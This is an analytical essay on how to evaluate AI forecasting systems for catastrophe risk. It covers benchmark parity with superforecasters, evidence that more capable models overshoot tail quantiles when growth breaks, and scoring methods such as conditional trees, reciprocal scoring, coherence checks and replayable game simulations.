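Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's stated range, and says that bots are therefore not penalized for their very worst forecasts. The rule keeps the scores finite, but an evaluator of catastrophe forecasts would want to detect a system that is occasionally disastrously wrong about a quantity.

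### How many of the questions are about rare events

ForecastBench has many questions about improbable events, but forecasting these differs from forecasting catastrophes. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Most of these questions were nearly settled, and predicting the result of a nearly decided election takes different knowledge from judging whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Good Judgment cites two fairly mundane market questions: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

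These near-certain questions also have very little effect on the Brier score. Suppose half of the market questions concerned events with a true chance of 2%, and a system forecast zero for all of them. Its average score would worsen by only 0.0002, about a hundredth of the margin by which Cassi's system beat the market. A system could reach parity on ForecastBench even if it rounded every small probability down to zero.

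Typical Metaculus questions in the spring were about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The topics included pandemics and nuclear risks, but 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. Almost none would have resolved that way if most had been about events with a 1% chance. A few dozen yes-or-no questions per season are too few to show whether a system's 1% forecasts should have been 0.1%, even though the logarithmic score heavily penalizes errors on rare events.

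The institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. In these, forecasters give the value that a quantity has a given chance of staying below. The questions could test forecasts of extreme outcomes if they cover, say, the 99th percentile, though checking such forecasts would still take many questions.

### Long horizons and strange events

ForecastBench has also not yet tested long-range forecasts of its dataset questions. It first collected forecasts in July 2024, so the first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and the first ten-year forecasts in 2034. The longest horizon with any results so far is one year, whereas AIRO's models forecast 24 years ahead when they answer for 2050. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026. If its forecasts began then, the dataset results behind the July announcement included at most its one-week and one-month forecasts.

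In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander is generally enthusiastic about AI forecasters. He thinks it would be foolish to doubt them on elections or on whether two countries will go to war within a year. But he writes that there is less data on "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events". He expects AI forecasters to beat the average person on such questions but is unsure whether they would beat the thoughtful people a reader already trusts.

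Alexander tried two AI forecasters on a question of this kind, the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put a lot of money and energy into such a treaty, didn't accept the answer, and admits that this is "a bad look" for someone who expects others to trust AI forecasters too little. His reason, that the question is too strange, could still be sound, but it applies equally to forecasts he might like better, such as AIRO's 6%.

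In the same essay, the two AI forecasters gave 7% and 8.8% for halving the rate of colds in the United States by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement shows that AI systems can reproduce what a skilled person would say about an unfamiliar long-range question, but it isn't evidence that the person would be right. In his November essay, Alexander treats how forecasting success declines on less traditional questions as something researchers still need to find out.

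### What parity supports

Parity with superforecasters is a good reason to consult AI systems instead on short-range questions. This could include AIRO's forecasts of cyber damage over the next six months, if the damage threshold is low enough that crossing it isn't rare.

A record of matching superforecasters on other questions is much weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. Even AI systems that fully matched superforecasters would have no more authority than they do, and accuracy in the XPT couldn't help decide between the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk and the experts' higher ones. AIRO's models also forecast a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 that is almost six times those superforecasters' 2022 median. Events since 2022 may justify much of the increase, but the models' record on other questions can't show that they do.

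The track record also comes partly from systems that AIRO does not use. The institute named entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as being at parity, while AIRO's four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, so AIRO's models may already have caught up or may soon. But AIRO selects its models for general capability, not forecasting accuracy, and in at least one experiment more capable models gave worse forecasts of extreme outcomes.

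## When more capable models give worse forecasts of the tail

AIRO chooses its models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes sense only if more capable models are also better forecasters. They are better on most yes-or-no questions. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that they do worse at one kind of numerical forecast, where a quantity's growth accelerates and then suddenly ends. All three work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs AIRO.

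Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* collected 11 datasets with this pattern through a public contest. One cause it identified was that models tend to repeat memorized sequences instead of following their instructions. The failure that Merrill and colleagues describe seems to come instead from stronger models' skill at spotting growth trends, which they then extrapolate too far.

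### Forecasting a strategy game

The first evidence comes from the strategy game Freeciv, in which civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. Software plays every side. The researchers pause each game at turn 60 and convert its state into a report of 300 lines or more, with tables, histories and a log of events. A model reads the report and makes forecasts for seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. No model can have seen these games in training, and the answers are available as soon as the game reaches those turns.

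The questions come in pairs and cover six quantities: treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score. In one pair, the model might forecast whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and how many it will have. For the number, the model gives its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. Merrill and colleagues join these points with straight lines to get a full distribution and compute its CRPS.

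In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) checked that the benchmark measures forecasting and not just reading. Nine selected models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, whose answers are stated directly in the report. Across 30 models, Brier scores on the game correlated at 0.43 with Brier scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

The game is very hard to forecast. For the last date, the nine models had an average Brier score of 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In a pilot study, ten people tried 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. A higher rank on this benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model forecasts well.

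### Opposite rankings from the same forecasts

Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by capability, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (index score 114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (155), and by accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models was always more accurate, and −1 that it was always less accurate.

| Questions and score | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
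|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, Brier score | +0.45 |
| Numerical, CRPS, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Numerical, CRPS, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |

The first row covers 27 models. The more capable models were better at yes-or-no questions and at short-range numerical ones, but worse at long-range numerical ones.

To rule out the possibility that the two kinds of question test different things, Merrill and colleagues derived yes-or-no forecasts from the numerical ones, using the median outcome as the threshold. They used the four quantities that often fall during a game, leaving out technologies, which can't fall, and overall score. Over all dates, the correlation was +0.50 for the derived Brier scores and −0.51 for the CRPS. The more capable models therefore looked better or worse on the same forecasts depending on the score used.

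A Brier score at one threshold doesn't measure how far a forecast extends beyond it. Suppose two models both give a 40% chance that a treasury will exceed 500 gold, but the first model's 90th percentile is 1,000 and the second's is 1 million. If the treasury ends at 300, their Brier scores are identical, but the second model's CRPS is far worse.

The evidence from the games alone is modest. The 95% interval for the −0.42 correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of models. The 330 numerical questions for each date come from 11 games, and a different 11 could have given a different result. Of the six quantities, only treasury had a statistically significant negative correlation on its own. Without treasury, the correlation for the other three quantities that often fall was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

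On the other hand, the pattern also appears among models from a single company. Across OpenAI's ten models, whose training methods are presumably more alike, the correlation for the four quantities was −0.80.

### An upper quantile that follows the growth

To find which part of the forecasts was responsible, Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y, the usual penalty, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) write it in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, is

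2 (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(q − y).

The average of this penalty over many evenly spaced quantile levels approximates the CRPS. At the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.2 for each unit the forecast is too high and 1.8 for each unit it is too low. A forecast that is too high therefore gets a small penalty unless the error is enormous.

For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the first date to −0.57 at the last, while the correlation at the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models raised their upper quantiles in line with the growth shown in the report, and those quantiles were far too high when a war or a collapse ended the growth.

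The games have many other features that could produce this pattern, so Merrill and colleagues also tested simulated epidemics. They generated 50 series of daily infections, showed the models 60 days of rising numbers without saying what they were, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. After the first 60 days, a public-health intervention cut transmission and cases eventually declined. The correlation was −0.62. On series that grew linearly before a similar drop, it was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore does not put the more capable models at a disadvantage.

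Accelerating growth matters because it makes extrapolation errors very large. A series that grows 10% a day is almost 500 million times as large after 210 days, while a straight line that has risen for 60 days is only about 4.5 times as high after another 210.

Merrill and colleagues did not include a control in which accelerating growth continues, though they would expect no inverse scaling there. In all their simulated epidemics, growth breaks by design after the data given to the models end. Such a test favors forecasters who always expect growth to stop, which is a version of the forecaster's dilemma. The simulation shows that more capable models do worse when growth breaks, but not how they would do if growth broke in only some of the series.

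The models in these comparisons differ in age, size, training data and developer. To separate two of the possible causes, Merrill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested each size before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model continued 100 epidemics and 100 linear series ten times, without giving any quantiles. The median CRPS at 210 days was:

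| Model | Epidemics | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

On the epidemics, both size and post-training made the forecasts worse, and together they did much more damage than either did separately. Post-training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one. (The means are useless here. For the larger model after post-training, the mean is about 4 × 10⁵⁴, although no simulated population has more than a million people.)

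This is the best evidence that size and training themselves contribute to the problem, but it covers a single model family. Post-training also combines several steps, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models real data, again as unlabeled numbers. In a separate test, they told the models what the numbers represented.

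| Data | Number of series | Correlation, unlabeled | Change when labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| US house prices from 2006, by city | 19 | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | 1,339 | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | 50 | +0.14 | not tested |

(The changes come from slightly different sets of models and series.)

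The first three rows have the same weakness as the simulated epidemics, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge. They chose these cases because the growth was known to have ended, so the results can't show how often models would fail this way in ordinary use. The number of series also overstates how much independent evidence there is, since the 60 countries were all going through the same pandemic and the 19 cities the same housing bubble.

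The measles data are better because Merrill and colleagues used every state and season before the vaccine that had enough data and a peak of at least 50 cases, however mild or severe the season was. The models received 12 weeks of data, starting at the late-summer low, and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks, fell to zero by about eight weeks, and was −0.41 at 20 weeks.

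This result depends a lot on a few models. When Merrill and colleagues left out the three models from Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks fell from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer significant. Those three had average errors of about 400 cases. Three models more capable than those, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had average errors of more than 100,000 cases, probably because of a few absurd forecasts. But when Merrill and colleagues repeatedly picked one model at random from each of 16 release families, the correlation was negative every time, with a median of −0.41.

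The influenza result supports their explanation, since they had predicted that the effect requires accelerating growth. Even the most explosive flu epidemics in their historical data had a median overshoot of only about threefold, much less than in the worst measles outbreaks. The correlation for those epidemics was weakly positive (+0.22), though it was based on only seven models.

### Telling the models what the numbers are

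A forecaster who sees only a rising list of numbers cannot tell that they are infections, which cannot keep rising once there is no one left to infect. If telling the forecaster what the numbers measure solved the problem, the problem would hardly matter for AIRO, whose models are told exactly what they are forecasting.

Labels helped in most cases but not all. Giving models the country and start date changed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. Part of this change may come from memory, because the models' training data probably included the later case counts. A vaguer label avoids most of this problem. When Merrill and colleagues told models only that the measles numbers described a communicable disease in a population, the correlation improved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

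Labels made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although the models knew the history. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. In its forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

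A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped less than a label. With the warning, the correlation stayed at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, but weakened to −0.26 for house prices.

So a model's upper quantiles may not reflect the relevant facts even when the model has them. The Freeciv models also had labels and hundreds of lines of context, and the correlation was still negative.

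### Overstated growth or overlooked disaster

For epidemics and hyperinflation, where high numbers mean disaster, the study suggests that more capable models overestimate catastrophe rather than underestimate it. These models put their upper quantiles higher, and their scores got worse because some of those quantiles were much too high.

In measles, the higher quantiles of the more capable models were closer to the actual seasonal peaks, according to Merrill and colleagues, but lost more on routine seasons. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose nine out of ten seasons have 100 cases in a given week and the tenth has 1,000. A cautious model always puts its 90th percentile at 200, and a bold one always puts it at 5,000. By the formula above, the penalties are:

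| Model | Routine season | Severe season | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (200) | 20 | 1,440 | 162 |
| Bold (5,000) | 980 | 800 | 962 |

The bold model is far worse overall, but an evaluator who looked only at the severe season would prefer it, even though its forecast was five times too high. Scoring only the measles peaks would probably have reversed the study's conclusion in the same way, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

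However, most of the models' upper quantiles were too low. If they had been right, 90% of outcomes would have fallen below the 90th percentile. On average across the models, only 61% did in the games at the last date, and only 21% in measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to outcomes near the median being more common than severe ones. That is hard to reconcile with the 16-week measles forecasts, where 79% of outcomes were above the 90th percentile. The poor scores more likely came from a minority of enormous overestimates that outweighed many smaller underestimates.

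For game treasuries, the disaster is a low number, and the models did underestimate that risk. Treasuries lost more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. Lee and colleagues report that at the two longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes were below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have been. But this error wasn't specific to the more capable models. Across the four quantities that often fall, capability had almost no correlation (+0.01) with how often outcomes were below the 10th percentile.

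Whether more capable models score worse also depends on the scale. Bosse and colleagues point out that when a quantity grows exponentially, scoring forecasts on the raw numbers penalizes overestimated growth more than underestimated growth. Over 210 days, overestimating the daily growth rate by one percentage point produces about eight times the error of underestimating it by the same amount. They recommend also computing the CRPS on the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes, which is the same as using the threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1/z. This makes the penalty for a tenfold overestimate much smaller.

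When Bosse and colleagues scored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, the ranking of the models changed. Missing the start of a rise counted more against a forecast, and missing a downturn counted less. In the ten-season example, a log scale reduces the bold model's average penalty from about six times the cautious model's to less than twice. Merrill and colleagues did not rescore their forecasts this way. The inverse scaling might shrink or disappear if they did, although a forecast that is seven million times too high would score very badly on any scale.

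Another remedy for huge errors is to cap them. A benchmark used in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) limits each score to 5 so that isolated failures can't dominate the average. A cap would be a poor choice for forecasts of catastrophe, because it can remove the incentive to allow for an outcome so extreme that the score would reach the cap either way.

AIRO asks for probabilities at fixed thresholds, not quantiles, but more capable models may still do worse at thresholds that outcomes rarely or never reach, such as 800 million deaths from AI. In measles forecasts, more capable models tended to get better Brier scores at every threshold that Merrill and colleagues tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. But the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds, so these models' poor CRPS results probably came from thresholds that few or no seasons reached.

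This is a reason to suspect that capable models could forecast small AI incidents well and still overestimate the probability of catastrophe. It is a weak reason, because AIRO's models weigh arguments and published estimates as well as extrapolating a curve. The study doesn't provide a factor for correcting AIRO's 6%.

### How far the result extends

The study's highest quantile is the 90th percentile, but the disputes about AI catastrophe are over chances of 1% or less. The forecasts contain no information about the shape of the distribution beyond that point.

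Work on other numerical forecasting systems suggests that performance at the 90th percentile does not reliably predict performance at more extreme percentiles. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a forecasting model that also produces five quantiles. Its released software repeats the outermost quantiles beyond that range, so a user who asks for the 99th percentile gets the highest quantile the model produced. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that several methods of correcting such forecasts performed about equally well at the quantiles they were fitted to, but differed when extended to the tail.

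Language models have similar trouble with wider ranges. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news. The best model's intervals contained the answer 79.1% of the time. When three of the models had to give 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, their coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose. Most models also did much worse on large quantities, with coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but below 65% for answers above 100,000.

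Yet newer models in that study generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Merrill and colleagues also found that coverage at the 90th percentile improved with capability, even as the CRPS got worse. Qin and Andriushchenko also score their intervals on a log scale, which reduces the penalty for very high forecasts, and probably few of their questions involve explosive growth that suddenly ends.

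Another concern is that Merrill and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest available level for almost all the models in the epidemic and price experiments. More reasoning could plausibly help a model account for the fact that growth ends. Qin and Andriushchenko found that more reasoning generally improved intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage, for example, rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort.

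The available tests suggest that limited reasoning isn't the main explanation. In the Freeciv experiment, the correlation at the last date was −0.56 among the 11 models that used their normal reasoning. This was stronger than the −0.42 for all models, but not statistically significant with so few. Merrill and colleagues also reran three of the most capable models on 300 measles series with much more reasoning. At 16 weeks, the largest improvement was about 22 cases, on errors of 520 to 628. GPT-5.1 improved by about 44 cases at 8 and 12 weeks, so the extra reasoning did help at medium range. Merrill and colleagues say a complete rerun is still needed.

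The models in the study are now old. They include none of AIRO's four, and the strongest scored 155 on the capabilities index, while AIRO's models forecast a top score of 176 by March 2027. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work on inverse scaling in which performance on many tasks got worse with size at first and then recovered in still larger models. They saw no recovery up to Claude Opus 4.6, but that is little evidence about models so much more capable.

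No independent group seems to have published a replication or a reply. The paper by Lee and colleagues comes from the same three people and uses the same games. Running AIRO's current models on new Freeciv games would be a cheap first check, and asking for the 99th percentile as well as the 90th would make it more informative.

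## Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

A forecast about a strategy game or a measles season gets a score within months, but a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can't get its final score until 2100, and only if people are still alive to score it.

### Why payment and reputation fail

Suppose a sponsor offers $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), payable in 2100, for a forecast of extinction. Someone who believes the risk is 2% would collect $999.60 for an honest report and $1,000 for reporting zero, since no one collects anything if extinction happens. This is the survival bias described earlier, but the delay is a bigger problem because it leaves forecasters with almost no financial incentive to do research, or even to lie. At 5% interest, $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $27 today, so lying gains the forecaster one cent. Weeks of research that moved their forecast from 5% to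 2% would gain them six cents.

Reputation has the same problem, because a forecaster who is 40 now would be 114 when the question resolves. Until then, readers can reward only what they can see, such as confidence or agreement with their own views. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that organizers who never observe the truth cannot reward the effort of finding it. The quality of the answers then depends on how much forecasters care about the truth for its own sake.

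Organizers can instead reward something that resolves sooner, if they are willing to assume that it has something to do with catastrophe.

### Earlier events that would change a forecast

One option is to score forecasters on events that would come before a catastrophe. Many such events are uninformative. For example, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on the XPT's short-run indicators.

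*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find better questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches on earlier events and gives a revised forecast of the final outcome at the end of each branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question.

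To measure a question's value, let u be a forecaster's current probability of extinction and c the probability of the earlier event. Let u₁ and u₀ be the probabilities of extinction they would give if the event does or does not happen. The value of information is

VOI = c D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) D(u₀, u), where

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The value of information (VOI) of an event is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on extinction to improve once they learn whether the event happened. The maximum is the value of learning whether extinction itself will happen, which is −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u), where u is the forecaster's probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues report VOI as a percentage of that maximum.

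One of their questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, or certain housing or jobs. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, this event a 0.5% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens. The remaining number follows from these:

0.1% = 0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × u₀, so u₀ ≈ 0.05%.

The forecaster's estimate rises a hundredfold if the event happens and falls by half if it doesn't. The VOI is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.0079. More than nine tenths of that VOI comes from the case where the event happens, which the forecaster considers a 1-in-200 chance.

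The table gives the average percentage for several events. "Concerned experts" are 11 specialists, most of whom put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Only four to six of them answered each question.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or other services by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
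| Developers shut down a costly AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system by 2070 is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet by 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The 3.55% in the second row depends heavily on the superforecaster in the example. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%.

For comparison, the team took ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated had a higher value than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The comparison is somewhat biased toward the team's method, because the team had shortlisted most of its own questions for their value and chose the platform questions for their popularity. But it does show that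 popularity is a poor guide to a question's value, since the popular questions about AI-made movies and chess had a value of practically zero.

Even the better questions would settle little by 2030. The interview questions with that deadline averaged 1.2% of the maximum for the superforecasters and 0.63% for the experts. The experts' average for later questions was 5.9%, so by their estimates, most of the useful evidence will arrive after 2030.

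The main weakness of a conditional tree is that nobody can check whether the updates are right. When the earlier question resolves, the forecaster gets an ordinary score for c, but no score for the claim that extinction would then have a 10% chance. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again after 2030 to see whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. That would test how well people predict their own updates, but it wouldn't show whether the updates are right. If organizers paid for high VOI, forecasters could also earn more by exaggerating how much the earlier questions would change their minds.

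The estimates don't seem very stable. Between July 2023 and early 2024, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates. Yet they had said that most of the listed events would multiply their estimates by 1.5 or less. The two forecasters may have changed their minds because of news or because of thinking through scenarios.

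A question can also be informative to two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore calculate a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two forecasters expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. It is negative if they expect to disagree more.

The interviews took a lot of work, and the evidence so far on whether AI models could replace them is discouraging. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own repeated forecasts would disagree on. The forecasts concerned 15 Metaculus questions and 59 basketball games. The predicted disagreements matched the real ones less often than a random relabeling of the same questions did. The paper also cites CruxBench, a benchmark that scores a question by how far its answer moves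 a prediction market. The strongest model on it scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that chose the time of the answer at random. Most of the models Reber and colleagues tested were small, so stronger ones may do better.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with other people's forecasts. The organizers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organizers can score the predictions the next day, even for a question about 2100.

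The hope is that people who expect the other group to research a question carefully will have to do the same research to predict its answer. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster who reports f tries to minimize

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)² + the cost of effort,

where θ is the truth, m is the average report of the others, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects θ and m to be. If everyone's research is unbiased and nobody has other information, both expectations equal the forecaster's own finding, so they report it. A larger prize then makes more research worthwhile.

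But people who forecast AI extinction do have other information, because they have all seen published estimates. Suppose a published estimate and a forecaster's own research deserve equal weight. If π is nine times α, the weight forecasters give their own research in equilibrium falls from 50% to about 9%. They give the published estimate too much weight because they know the others have seen it too.

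Forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one person always works hard and believes that hard work leads to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI extinction, since the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts worked on the question for months and their median forecasts were 0.38% and 3%.

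Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomized test on ordinary questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a reciprocal group competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The accuracy and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the control group.

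On these questions, the study's superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so predicting their forecasts was nearly the same as predicting the outcomes. The panel has no such incentive to be accurate on an extinction question.

The test also provides little evidence about tails. Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group across all five (p = 0.03). But the researchers added up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, which is not a proper score because forecasters would get the best expected result by giving the same central value for all five percentiles.

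In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policy options would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed on which policies would work, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

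The XPT used a version of this method for its long-run questions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could arise even if the risk is not low. The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, perhaps because they assumed that others thought as they did. When errors are measured in percentage points, that assumption hurts the scores of people with high estimates most. If the group's median is 1%, someone at 10% who expects agreement is wrong by 9 percentage points, while someone at 0.1% is wrong by only 0.9, although both are wrong by a factor of ten.

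A more basic objection is that reciprocal scoring can reward a shared error. If everyone's research is wrong in the same direction and by the same amount, they can predict one another as well as if it were right. For example, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who predicted that answer exactly would have had a perfect reciprocal score, but anyone who gave 2.3% as their own forecast got a Brier score of 0.95 when AI succeeded. With the XPT's experts as the panel, the best answer would have been 8.6%, so the choice of panel strongly affects which forecasts look good.

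In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They treat reciprocal scores as a "silver standard", which they would trust only where the scores reduce noise or bias or help predict measurable events. To test this, they propose pairing every slow-resolving question with a reciprocal one and checking whether the reciprocal forecasts predict later results. Before the XPT, they projected that accuracy would fade more slowly over time with reciprocal scoring than without it.

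### Contradictory probabilities

An evaluator can find some errors by checking whether a person's forecasts contradict each other, without waiting for outcomes or asking what other people think. For example, a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be more likely than one by 2100. In the conditional-tree survey, the software multiplied each person's probability of the earlier event by their probability of extinction given that event, then compared the product with their overall probability of extinction. The product can't be larger, but McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters often gave contradictory answers at first.

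Suppose the superforecaster in the earlier example had given the event a 2% chance instead of 0.5%. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of extinction if the event happens gives a 0.2% chance of both, yet the same person gave extinction only a 0.1% chance overall. If they change both the 0.2% and the 0.1% to 0.15%, their total Brier score for the two forecasts improves in every possible case. It improves by 0.0000005 if extinction follows the event or doesn't happen at all, and by about 0.001 if extinction comes without the event. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any contradictory set of probabilities, there is a consistent set with a better Brier score whatever happens.

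But the check can't show which number was wrong. This forecaster could remove the contradiction by doubling the probability of extinction to 0.2%, by halving the probability of the earlier event, or by halving the probability of extinction given that event. People asked to "revise your answers" may only change whichever number they care about least.

Coherent forecasts can also be absurd. Someone who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero never contradicts themselves, and neither does someone who gives extinction a 98% chance by 2030 and a 99% chance by 2100. Coherence is a reasonable minimum for forecasters who give tiny probabilities, but it can't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%, because a forecaster could hold either estimate without contradiction.

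A gentler and perhaps more useful check is to tell forecasters what their answers imply, as Stan Pinsent suggested in a comment on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics is being consistent, but may not have realized that they were attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. They might want to reconsider.

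### Worlds that can run again

The real world runs only once, so an evaluator sees whether a catastrophe happened but never how likely it was. In a simulated world, the evaluator can save the current state, run the simulation from that point thousands of times with different random events, and count how often a catastrophe follows. According to Alexander, this is part of the reason the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv.

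Replays are especially helpful for rare events. When someone forecasts 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, the mistake adds only 0.000081 to their expected Brier score. Even a perfect forecast would have an expected score about 120 times that amount. With replays, the evaluator can estimate the true probability and calculate the penalty for the mistake directly. After 10,000 replays, an estimate of a 1% probability has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so one saved game is enough to show that 0.1% was wrong. With a single outcome per question, the same comparison took hundreds of questions.

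Karger and colleagues also want to use simulated worlds to train forecasters. Forecasters could practice judging probabilities below 1% and learn to distinguish systems that correct themselves from systems where a small disturbance can grow out of control. They suggest that forecasters practice choosing informative questions in games such as Battleship, where researchers can calculate the ideal question.

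Replays could test the assumptions behind the other substitutes too, which nobody can do with extinction itself. If a forecaster says that an early war would raise a civilization's chance of collapse from 2% to 10%, the evaluator can count how many of the continuations with an early war end in collapse. Organizers could also reward players for predicting one another's forecasts, then check whether the winners' own forecasts were closest to the true frequency.

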